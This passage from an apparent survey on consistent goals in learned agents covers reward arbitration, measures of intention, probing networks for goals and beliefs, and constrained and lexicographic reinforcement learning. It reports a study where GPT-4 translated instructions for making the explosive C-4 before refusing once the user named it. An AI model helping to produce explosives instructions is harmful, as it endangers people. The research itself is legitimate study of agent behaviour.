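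To fix this, each sub-agent can estimate its own reward under the policy that the arbitrator actually follows. Suppose the arbitrator would deliver A on the next step. Waiting is worth 0.9 to the sub-agent for A and nothing to the sub-agent for B, or 0.9 in total, so the robot delivers A now. If the arbitrator would wait forever, waiting is worth nothing to either sub-agent, and the robot should deliver something. Russell and Zimdars get these estimates with Sarsa, an algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next. They show that Sarsa sub-agents, unlike Q-learning sub-agents, lead to the best overall policy.

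Laroche and colleagues' proof for their own version is short:

1. Each sub-agent's estimate is its immediate reward plus the discounted value, for its own objective, of the arbitrator's next action.
2. All the sub-agents use the same next action, so the sum of their estimates is the total immediate reward plus the discounted total value of that action.
3. The arbitrator chooses the action with the highest total value, so the sum satisfies the Bellman equation for the best overall policy.

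The proof requires every sub-agent to see the full state. Designers often split a task so that each sub-agent can ignore most of the state, but then a sub-agent cannot reliably predict what the arbitrator will do, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Laroche and colleagues tested both assumptions in a maze game where a character collects fruit and avoids two ghosts, with one sub-agent for each possible piece of fruit. When each sub-agent assumed it was in control and had a discount factor of 0.9, the character went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came near. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 removed the problem and gave nearly optimal play, but made the agent so short-sighted that it could no longer detect distant fruit when the researchers added noise to the rewards. Sub-agents that predicted the arbitrator's actions played nearly as well with a discount factor of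 0.9 and handled noise much better, even though each saw only part of the state.

Consistent estimates also help people who want to know why a policy chose an action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues explain an agent's choices by comparing how much of each type of reward it expects from each action, and they report that many earlier algorithms learned inconsistent values for these types. They use a variant of Q-learning that provably converges to an optimal policy and to the correct value for each type. If we used the inconsistent estimates in the table to explain why the robot waits, we would say that waiting leads to two future deliveries, when the robot can make only one and will in fact make neither.

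## Finding out which goals and beliefs a learned policy has

Suppose a learned policy controls a delivery robot that has 50 units of charge and three parcels to deliver, each needing 20 units. The robot delivers two, sets off towards the third office with 10 units left and runs out of charge in a corridor. It may have been pursuing three deliveries that it could not make together. It may have misread its gauge, in which case its goals were consistent with its beliefs and only a belief was wrong. Or its training may have given it no reason to avoid running out of charge. If the robot were a symbolic agent, its programmer could read its goals and beliefs in its goal base and belief base. With a learned policy, the programmer has to infer them from what the robot does or from its activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs.

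### Translating policies into plans

In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) translate policies into plans and plans into policies. They define an intention as a state that the agent has committed to reach, and a plan as a sequence of actions for reaching it. To extract a plan, they start in the current state and follow the policy, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until they reach a state with a higher value than its neighbours. That state is the intention, and continuing from there gives the next intention. They also prove that a BDI agent that always chooses the best intention and the best plan takes the same actions as an optimal policy, as long as both break ties in the same way.

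For the stranded robot, this procedure finds the two completed deliveries but misses the attempt at the third. With 10 units left, the robot can't reach any state that is worth more than the others, so there is no further peak. The procedure also cannot return an inconsistent set of intentions, because it takes them all from a single path that reaches every one of them.

To go in the other direction, from plans to a policy, Simari and Parsons assign rewards that increase with each step of a plan, one plan at a time. A standard algorithm then extends the policy to states that no plan covers. They argue that the resulting policy follows every plan, but it cannot do so when two plans require different actions in the same state. If the plan for parcel A leaves the mailroom by the lift and the plan for parcel B leaves it by the ramp, a policy based only on the robot's location can follow just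 one of them. To allow both, the state must also record which deliveries the robot has finished. Simari and Parsons describe their mappings as "of theoretical rather than practical value", partly because anyone who already has an optimal policy can run it.

### Comparing a policy with the best and worst alternatives

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, measures how strongly a policy's behaviour suggests that it aims at some outcome. The measure needs a Markov decision process that describes the environment, and three probabilities:

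- P_max, the chance of the outcome under the policy that makes it most likely
- P_min, the chance under the policy that makes it least likely
- P, the chance under the policy in question

Agency, P_max − P_min, measures how much the agent's choices matter to the outcome. The intention quotient is (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min). It is 1 if the policy does as much as possible to bring the outcome about and 0 if it does as much as possible to prevent it. For a series of states, Cano Córdoba averages the quotients and gives more weight to states with more agency.

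The main test is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road, with a parked truck blocking the view. Cano Córdoba wrote the driver's program to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. During the collision, the quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, because the driver could do little on the slippery surface. The method requires an agency of at least 0.5 to reach any verdict and a quotient of at least 0.75 to find intent, so it generated similar scenarios with a drier road, a clearer view or a less cautious pedestrian. Adding 20 of these raised the average quotient to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, just enough to find intent.

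Cano Córdoba then compared this driver with two others. A cautious driver had a quotient of 0.14, well below the 0.25 threshold for evidence against intent. A reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian had a quotient of 0.53, and the result was inconclusive even with 100 scenarios. The measure therefore ranked the three drivers correctly when the answer was known in advance, which is encouraging, though the test was fairly easy.

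The measure can miss a goal when an agent has several, because it counts successes and so cannot detect an attempt that was certain to fail. Suppose a robot with 50 units sets out to deliver both A and B, delivers A and gets stuck on the way to B. Its quotient is 1 for A and 0 for B, the same as if it had tried to deliver only A. The measure does better when success is uncertain. In Bratman's linked video games, where playing both games lowered the chance of hitting target 1 from 30% to 21%, the quotient is 0.7 for each target, although the player cannot hit both.

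The measure also ignores beliefs. Cano Córdoba describes a car that misreads speed-limit signs of 30 as 80. The car speeds up in slow zones, so it appears to intend to break the limit even though it is trying to obey it. Cano Córdoba accepts this result because the danger to other road users is the same either way. But a designer who wants to repair the car needs to know whether the fault is in its goals or in its reading of signs.

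### Guaranteeing an outcome to see whether the agent intended it

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) instead say that an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

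This separates outcomes that always occur together. In the earlier example, parcel A arrives if and only if the robot finishes its round with 30 units of charge, so both outcomes have the same intention quotient under every policy. If a colleague were going to deliver A, the robot would do just as well to stay where it is, so it intends A's arrival. If someone were instead going to drain the battery to 30 units, staying would still be worse than delivering A, so the robot does not intend to finish with 30 units. Khaitovich and Özgün get this result only if the modeller lists which statements solve which problems. Here it follows from a causal model, in which one can change the battery's charge without moving the parcel.

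The full definition has to handle agents with several reasons, and outcomes that depend on chance. It uses a structural causal influence model, which specifies the agent's decision, the chance events, how each variable depends on others, and the agent's utility. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. A setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out. To find out what an agent intends with a policy π, one does the following:

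1. Choose another policy π′ that the agent could have followed.
2. Choose a set of outcomes and, for each one, the settings in which to guarantee it.
3. Calculate the expected utility of π′ when those outcomes turn out, in those settings, as they would under π.
4. Check whether this is at least as high as the expected utility of π without any guarantees.
5. If so, check that no smaller set of outcomes or settings would have been enough. The agent intends the outcomes in this minimal set, in those settings.

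In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice donates to charity intending to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. If she got only one of these benefits, she would keep her money. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which she does not care about. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so donating is worth 12 − 6 = 6.

| Guaranteed even if Alice keeps her money | Value of keeping the money | At least as good as donating? |
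| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | no |
| The newsletter | 0 | no |
| One benefit | 4 | no |
| Two benefits | 8 | yes |
| Two benefits and the newsletter | 8 | yes, but not minimal |
| All three benefits | 12 | yes, but not minimal |

Any two benefits form a minimal set. Alice therefore intends to help people and look good, and she also intends each of the other two pairs. She does not intend to get the newsletter, because it is never needed.

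Ward and colleagues conclude that Alice intends all three benefits. With these numbers, she intends each benefit and each pair, but not the three together, because the third is redundant once the other two are guaranteed. Agglomeration therefore fails, even though the benefits do not conflict. This failure seems to be an artifact of requiring minimal sets. If the values add up, the three benefits form one minimal set only when each is worth more than the donation costs, and then Alice would donate for any one of them.

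Intended outcomes can also differ between settings. Suppose a spy wants enemy submarines to enter a minefield, which is equally likely to be to the east or the west, and signals the minefield's location to them. If the spy signalled the wrong side instead, guaranteeing that the submarines go east when the mines are in the east would make up for only half of the loss, so the minimal set also needs them to go west when the mines are in the west. The spy intends both outcomes, but never in the same setting. Similarly, in the linked video games, the player intentionally hits target 1 in the settings where only that shot succeeds, and target 2 where only the other does. This matches Bratman's view that a hit would be intentional. It does not settle whether the player intended the hit beforehand, because the definition covers only the intention *with which* someone acts.

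Under this definition, the outcomes that an agent intends in a setting all occur together in the agent's own model, so they are always jointly consistent with its beliefs. A consistency check can therefore find a conflict only by comparing that model with an accurate one. For example, if a robot has 50 units but believes it has 70, both deliveries succeed in its model and it intends both, although one of them never happens in an accurate model.

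### Tests on a game agent and a language model

An observer usually cannot see an agent's causal model or utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. It replaces the comparison of utilities in steps 3 and 4 with a test of whether the agent changes its policy when the outcomes are guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally after every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it benefits.

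Ward and colleagues apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed its route, so it did intend to get the coin.

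The test with the coin in front cannot by itself rule out that the first agent had two goals, because an agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also collect the coin and keep running. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason, and that checking every combination of outcomes is not feasible. Placing the coin off the route is more informative, because an agent that wants both has to make a detour to get it. The first agent ignored coins in other places too.

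They also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt that guaranteed some outcome:

- A user thinks they are having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for help and not to treat themselves. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends aspirin. This is evidence that it intended the user to get medical help.
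- GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana". It gives hints until the user says the word, and then stops. If the user says "apple" instead, it keeps hinting.
- GPT-4 also learns that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It aims for "monkey" first and then changes its hints, so it intended the intermediate step as well.

These are single conversations, so they don't measure a success rate, and a fourth one went less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized the text as instructions for C-4 until the user named it, in which case the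 added sentence changed a belief. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the sentence made it prioritize avoiding harm more and being helpful less. An intervention meant to guarantee one outcome can also change a belief or a priority.

### Goals and beliefs inside networks

Researchers can also look for goals in a network's activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

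Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. They predicted the network's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the square to the cheese. The prediction was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. But a single goal that trades off closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner might produce much the same pattern. Under either account, it is odd that straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, since a straight line through walls is a poor measure of a route's length.

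The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. In 11 of them, high activations tracked the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from other mazes. The network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered it more effectively, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues did not find the circuits for the corner.

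Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations, but they could just as well be beliefs about where the cheese is. After the edit, the network heads for a place without cheese, as it would if it had the same goal and a false belief. The experiment shows that these activations influence where the network goes, but not whether they represent a goal or a belief.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, try to separate an agent's goals from its beliefs by reading out the beliefs and then judging its actions by them. Their agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It sees a grid as text, including all the walls, and moves one step at a time towards a goal square. They trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a fact from the model's activations, to identify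 what was in each square.

The best type of probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but it was poor at finding walls. Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. They infer that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

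Of these methods, this one comes closest to testing a learned policy's actions against its own beliefs, but the evidence is mixed. About 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded maps of its supposed beliefs did. The decoded maps did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal. When they replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved, its choices changed only if they replaced the activations in every layer at once. The probes may therefore have read information that the model was not using at that point.

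Arghal and colleagues also tested how the model handles several goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this competed with the goal in the prompt. A false belief that the key might be needed could equally explain the behaviour.

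For a joint check, knowing a policy's plans would be even more useful than knowing its goals. Arghal and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 that found language models selecting later outputs before writing the text in between. They also trained a decoder to read a model's next ten moves from its activations all at once. The decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about the problem and 66.5% of the time afterward. It got the first five moves right in at most 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction. Checking whether a robot is about to attempt three deliveries would require reading much longer plans much more reliably.

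### Whether language models act on their stated beliefs

One can also ask a language model what its goals and beliefs are. The answers are useful for a consistency check only if the model acts on them, and earlier studies cast doubt on this. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that models' words often don't match their actions. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found problems both with how coherently models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives and with how well their decisions fit those beliefs.

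*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information the model has about an outcome. If it does, the model's decision should not help to predict the outcome any further. On a heart-disease task, the decisions of GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models did help, so the models were using information that their stated probabilities left out.

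Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give a more positive picture of recent models. They tested models on three tasks: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of a social deduction game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per task, they gave a model 16 separate prompts, using three to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision that depended on it.

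They then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. Each decision has its own constants α and β, with β above zero, and the log-odds of choosing "yes" are

α + β × (log-odds of z).

A higher belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to choose either option when the log-odds of z are −α/β. For example, if α is 1.39 and β is 2, this happens when z is one third.

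Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. On their main measure, a score of 0.5 means the predictions rank the answers no better than chance, and 1 means they rank them perfectly. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models did much worse. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so asking these models for a probability is a reasonable way to measure their beliefs.

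They also presented the same decision in different ways. A bet that wins 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when the event is more than one third likely, so a model should treat it the same way as an instruction to act above a probability of one third. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet, while the strongest model showed little difference. Some of the disagreement with the earlier studies may therefore come from differences in the models tested. Smolin and Wilder add that a model's answers can look incompatible even when it has one underlying belief, if it converts that belief into decisions differently depending on the prompt.

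A belief can also vary between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Someone checking an agent's plan should therefore ask about the agent's beliefs during the same run that produced the plan.

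*Whether a goal stays fixed* during a run is harder to test. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model playing twenty questions has to secretly choose an object, keep to it and answer yes-or-no questions about it. If two answers contradict each other, the failure is obvious. But the model's choice can also change without any contradiction, as long as some object fits all the answers so far. An intention in Bratman's sense has to persist, so consistent answers don't establish that the model has one.

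Researchers often test methods for finding a model's goals on models they have fine-tuned to have a known unusual trait. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same questions repeatedly, but models with narrow fine-tuning often did. Neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction on these questions. A method may therefore work on an incoherent test model but fail on a coherent model, or the reverse.

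Another option is to have an agent write down its beliefs before it acts. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, translated such notes into logic and used a solver to find contradictions. This caught some errors, but even when the notes are consistent, the agent's action may not depend on them.

### Conflicting goals, one mixed goal or a false belief

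The main objection to all these methods is that too many explanations fit the same behaviour. Wilder writes in the blog post *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour is rational for an agent with strange enough beliefs and preferences. The maze network might have separate goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, a single goal that combines them, or only the goal of reaching the cheese and a mistaken belief, left over from training, that the cheese is in the corner. The result of a consistency check depends on which explanation is correct. Two separate goals may conflict, a single combined goal has nothing to conflict with, and a goal paired with a false belief is still consistent with what the agent takes to be true.

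The objection is strongest when an observer can only watch. An observer who can change the situation can test explanations that make different predictions. For the stranded robot, suppose there are three:

- **Separate goals:** for each parcel on board, some part of the network steers towards that parcel's office, whatever the charge.
- **One goal:** the robot maximizes the number of deliveries and knows its charge. After two deliveries nothing it does can raise the total, so driving on costs it nothing.
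- **False belief:** the robot wants to make deliveries without running out of charge, but it reads the gauge as 70.

| Change | Separate goals | One goal | False belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install a gauge that the robot reads correctly | still sets off | may still set off | stops after two deliveries |
| Have a colleague deliver the third parcel | stops after two deliveries | has no reason to stop or drive on | stops after two deliveries |
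| After two deliveries, add a parcel that takes 10 units | may head for either office | delivers the new parcel | may head for either office |

The second change, which is Ward and colleagues' test, cannot distinguish separate goals from a false belief, because in both cases the robot was trying to deliver the third parcel, so the new gauge is needed for that. The extra parcel then distinguishes separate goals from a single goal, though this may take several trials because a robot with separate goals will sometimes choose the new parcel by chance.

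Similar tests would help in the other examples. If the maze network goes to the corner because it expects cheese there, it should leave when it arrives and finds none, whereas a network whose goal is the corner should stay. If GPT-OSS-20B collects useless keys because it thinks they might open something, telling it clearly that there are no doors should stop it. If it continues, a competing goal or habit is more likely.

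A model's choices can also rule out a single mixed goal. *Incoherent Values?* looks for cycles in which a model prefers A to B and B to an improved version of A, but also prefers the improved version to A. No fixed weighting of goals can produce such a cycle, because it would have to score the improved version above itself. The study finds that language models are still not fully coherent in this sense. But a cycle does not show which goals conflict, and a defender of the single goal can always reply that the wording of each question changed what the model valued.

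An observer therefore has to limit the possible explanations in advance. Smolin and Wilder do this by requiring that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without this requirement, they could have fitted almost any set of answers, and a good fit would have meant very little. Arghal and colleagues mention an older result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal. But the result assumes that the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalizes perfectly, and no current language model meets those conditions.

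Theoretical work gives some hope of identifying a policy's beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for recovering this model with limited error. One could do something similar with the robot by offering it a choice between a short errand and a longer, more valuable one, and varying the length of the longer one. The longest errand it accepts indicates how much charge it believes it has. This works only if the robot responds sensibly to new errands, and a policy that has learned a single delivery round may not.

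Even a correct account of an agent's past behaviour may not hold in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on a model of the world and derive limits on how well its behaviour in familiar environments predicts what it will do in unfamiliar ones. If the robot always had enough charge for every parcel during testing, it would have behaved the same whether it checks its battery before each delivery or ignores it. To distinguish these two policies, the tests have to include rounds in which the robot doesn't have enough charge to deliver every parcel.

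## Enforcing consistency in learned policies

If a symbolic robot has accepted two deliveries that its battery cannot support, a programmer can delete one of them from the goal base. The designer of a learned policy has to intervene elsewhere, and the five main options are the training objective, the task description, each action just before the robot takes it, a symbolic program around the network, and the text that a language model writes about its goals. The examples use the same robot as before, with 50 units of charge, parcel A (20 units) and parcel B (40 units).

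### Thresholds in the training objective

Constrained reinforcement learning gives an agent a reward to maximize and one or more costs to keep below a limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form: find the policy π with the highest expected reward J(π) among those whose expected total cost J_C(π) is at most d. The usual method turns this into a problem without constraints:

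max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how heavily the cost is penalized. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, which rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that the policy is learning from the reward minus λ times the cost, so a designer can reuse ordinary algorithms.

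Take the dispatcher's earlier condition, that A should arrive as often as possible provided that B arrives in at least half of the rounds. Let the reward be 1 for delivering A, let the cost be 1 for a round without B, and let the limit be 0.5. If B currently arrives with probability b and the step size is η, the update is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(0.5 − b))

With λ initially at 0.8 and η = 0.5, delivering A earns 1 and delivering B avoids a penalty of 0.8, so the best policy always delivers A. That makes b zero, and λ rises to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05. Now B is worth more, so the robot always delivers B, b is 1, and λ falls back to 0.8. The cycle repeats.

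Averaged over training, B arrives in half of the rounds, as the dispatcher wanted, but neither of the two policies is right, because one never delivers B and the other never delivers A. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Dissipative Saddle Flow Dynamics* (2022) explains this kind of oscillation with a simpler problem, in which x is adjusted to lower the product xy and y is adjusted to raise it. Under the usual updates, x and y circle around the solution forever.

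*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* states that the multiplier method is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy with unlimited data, because constrained problems of this type have no duality gap. In other words, the best value at the right multiplier equals the best value under the constraint. This holds for the robot, where both values are 0.5 at λ = 1. But at that multiplier the two parcels earn equal rewards, which, as before, give the robot no reason to flip a fair coin. One remedy is to save policies throughout training and pick one at random each round.

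*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses how far agents exceed their limits on average over training, and lists the assumptions it needs:

- The costs are bounded.
- Each policy update comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for the current multipliers.
- Some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.

The assumption about updates is hard for a neural network to satisfy. Slater's condition can also fail even when the constraints are feasible. If each parcel must arrive in at least half of the rounds, the fair coin is the only policy that meets both constraints, and it meets them with no slack.

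### When the thresholds cannot all be met

Now suppose each parcel must arrive in at least 60% of rounds, which the battery makes impossible. Each parcel has its own multiplier, which rises in proportion to that parcel's shortfall. The robot delivers at most one parcel per round, so the two shortfalls add up to at least 0.2. With η = 0.5, the sum of the multipliers therefore grows by at least 0.1 at every update, without limit. The robot keeps switching to whichever parcel has the higher multiplier, and on average each arrives in half of the rounds. With thresholds of 90% for A and 50% for B, the averages would be 70% and 30%, each 20 percentage points too low.

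Nobody chose this compromise, and the training procedure raises no error. Multipliers that keep growing are a warning sign, but they also grow when learning is slow. If the designer has a model of the environment, they can use the linear program to test the thresholds conclusively before training.

Sharing the shortfall among constraints is also wrong when some matter more than others. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained drones to enter a tunnel one at a time without hitting the wall, getting too close together, or drifting too far apart. The limit on being too far apart was soft, so the drones could break it if necessary. The three comparison methods could not prioritize the hard constraints, and their drones hit the wall. The paper's method ranks the constraints, and its drones got through.

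A designer can instead decide in advance how to loosen infeasible thresholds. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses a method by Hounie and colleagues that penalizes the relaxation of each constraint and finds the best relaxation during training. For the robot with two thresholds of 60%, the relaxations have to total at least 20 percentage points. If the penalty is the square of each relaxation, both thresholds drop to 50%. If the penalty for A is tripled, A's threshold drops to 55% and B's to 45%.

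This matters most when a designer relies entirely on thresholds. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the ordinary reward to zero and writes every goal as a constraint, so that the multipliers replace hand-picked weights. This saves a lot of tuning, but only if the thresholds are compatible. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) warns that learning constraints from data may make infeasible constraints more likely.

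### Objectives in order of priority

Lexicographic reinforcement learning avoids infeasibility by ranking the objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the best policies in stages. The first stage keeps the policies that do best on the top objective, and each later stage keeps the remaining policies that do best on the next objective. At least one policy always remains. If A ranks above B, the robot always delivers A and never B.

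One of their algorithms learns a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. To choose an action, it keeps the actions whose estimates for the top objective are within a tolerance τ of the best, then does the same for each of the other objectives in order. The tolerance matters a great deal. Suppose the robot's top objective is not to get stranded and its second is to deliver parcels:

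| Plan | Chance of getting stranded | Average deliveries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at the dock | 0% | 0 |
| Deliver one parcel | 1% | 0.99 |
| Deliver two parcels | 10% | 1.9 |

With no tolerance, the robot stays at the dock forever, because every delivery carries some risk. With a tolerance of 0.05 it delivers one parcel, and with 0.15 it delivers two. Few dispatchers would want a delivery robot to follow the strict version, in which the smallest gain in the top objective outweighs any gain in the next. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which derives lexicographic objectives from axioms about preferences, accepts this strict version.

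Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The states and actions must be finite in number, the rewards must be bounded, and the agent must either discount future rewards or be sure to reach a terminal state. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, which also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Finally, τ must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. Taken literally, this last condition fails whenever two actions are equally good for some objective, which is when the next objective should decide between them. The condition makes more sense if it covers only actions whose values differ. Even then, as Skalse and colleagues say, a designer usually cannot know the limit beforehand.

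For any tolerance τ, they also prove the weaker result that the long-run loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.5, so a tolerance that looks small for one decision can add up over many.

Another of their algorithms improves the policy directly. While it improves one objective, it uses multipliers to keep the higher-priority objectives from falling much below the levels they have already reached. Unlike in constrained reinforcement learning, the designer does not have to give a number for how safe the robot can be. Neither algorithm guarantees safe behaviour during training.

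Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained ones in three simulated environments, running each algorithm ten times:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region.** Their value-based algorithm earned the most reward of the safer methods.
- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** The value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward at all, much like the robot that stays at the dock. Their two policy-based algorithms were about as safe as two of the rival methods and earned more.
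- **Driving through a busy intersection.** Every algorithm collided about as often as a car that acts at random, though some still learned to reach the destination more often.

Skalse and colleagues describe the last result as failing gracefully, because the algorithms fell back on the second objective. That seems generous for a safety constraint, since the car reached its destination but crashed as often as a random driver. A designer would need to add a minimum level of safety, below which the car does not drive.

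Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees and that some failed to reach the goal state. Skalse and colleagues offer proofs, but the condition on the tolerance limits how much a designer can rely on them.

A ranking is also easy to get wrong when it is compressed into one number. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write scientific ideas, which it scores on nine yes-or-no criteria, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise the reward counts all nine. If each criterion is worth 1, an idea that meets every primary criterion earns 5, while one that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7. The formula therefore gives the second idea a higher reward,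 although the ranking puts it lower.

### A record of which goals remain open

None of these methods gives the policy a list of its goals. A designer can supply one by writing the task in temporal logic and having software compile it into an automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton that also gives rewards as it changes state.

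Take the goal ◇A ∧ ◇B, that A arrives at some point and B arrives at some point. Its automaton has four states:

| State | Goals still open | If A arrives | If B arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u0 | A and B | go to u1 | go to u2 |
| u1 | B | stay | go to u3 |
| u2 | A | go to u3 | stay |
| u3 | none | stay | stay |

The policy receives the machine's current state along with the robot's location and charge. It can therefore learn to drive past A's office when the machine is in state u1 and to stop there when it is in state u2. The machine also handles the earlier task of visiting two offices in either order, because it records the first visit.

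When the input includes the machine's state, the guarantees of ordinary reinforcement learning apply again, provided the robot detects events correctly. If the robot leaves A at the wrong door and a sensor registers a delivery, the machine wrongly marks A as delivered. The machine can also become very large, because it needs a state for every combination of open goals.

Encoding goals in an automaton does not ensure that they are compatible. With 50 units of charge, the robot can never reach u3. If it is rewarded only for reaching u3, every policy receives zero reward, so training has no signal to learn from. If it is rewarded for each delivery, it delivers one parcel and the other remains undelivered when the round ends. To find the conflict, the designer has to combine the automaton with a model of the battery and test whether any policy reaches u3.

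The designer could also add a rule that closes B when the charge drops below what B needs. The machine would then keep each goal until it is achieved or impossible, much as Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps its intentions. But the list of goals is part of the task, not the network, so the machine may show B as open when B has no effect on the network's actions, or show B as closed when previously learned behaviour still sends the robot towards B's office.

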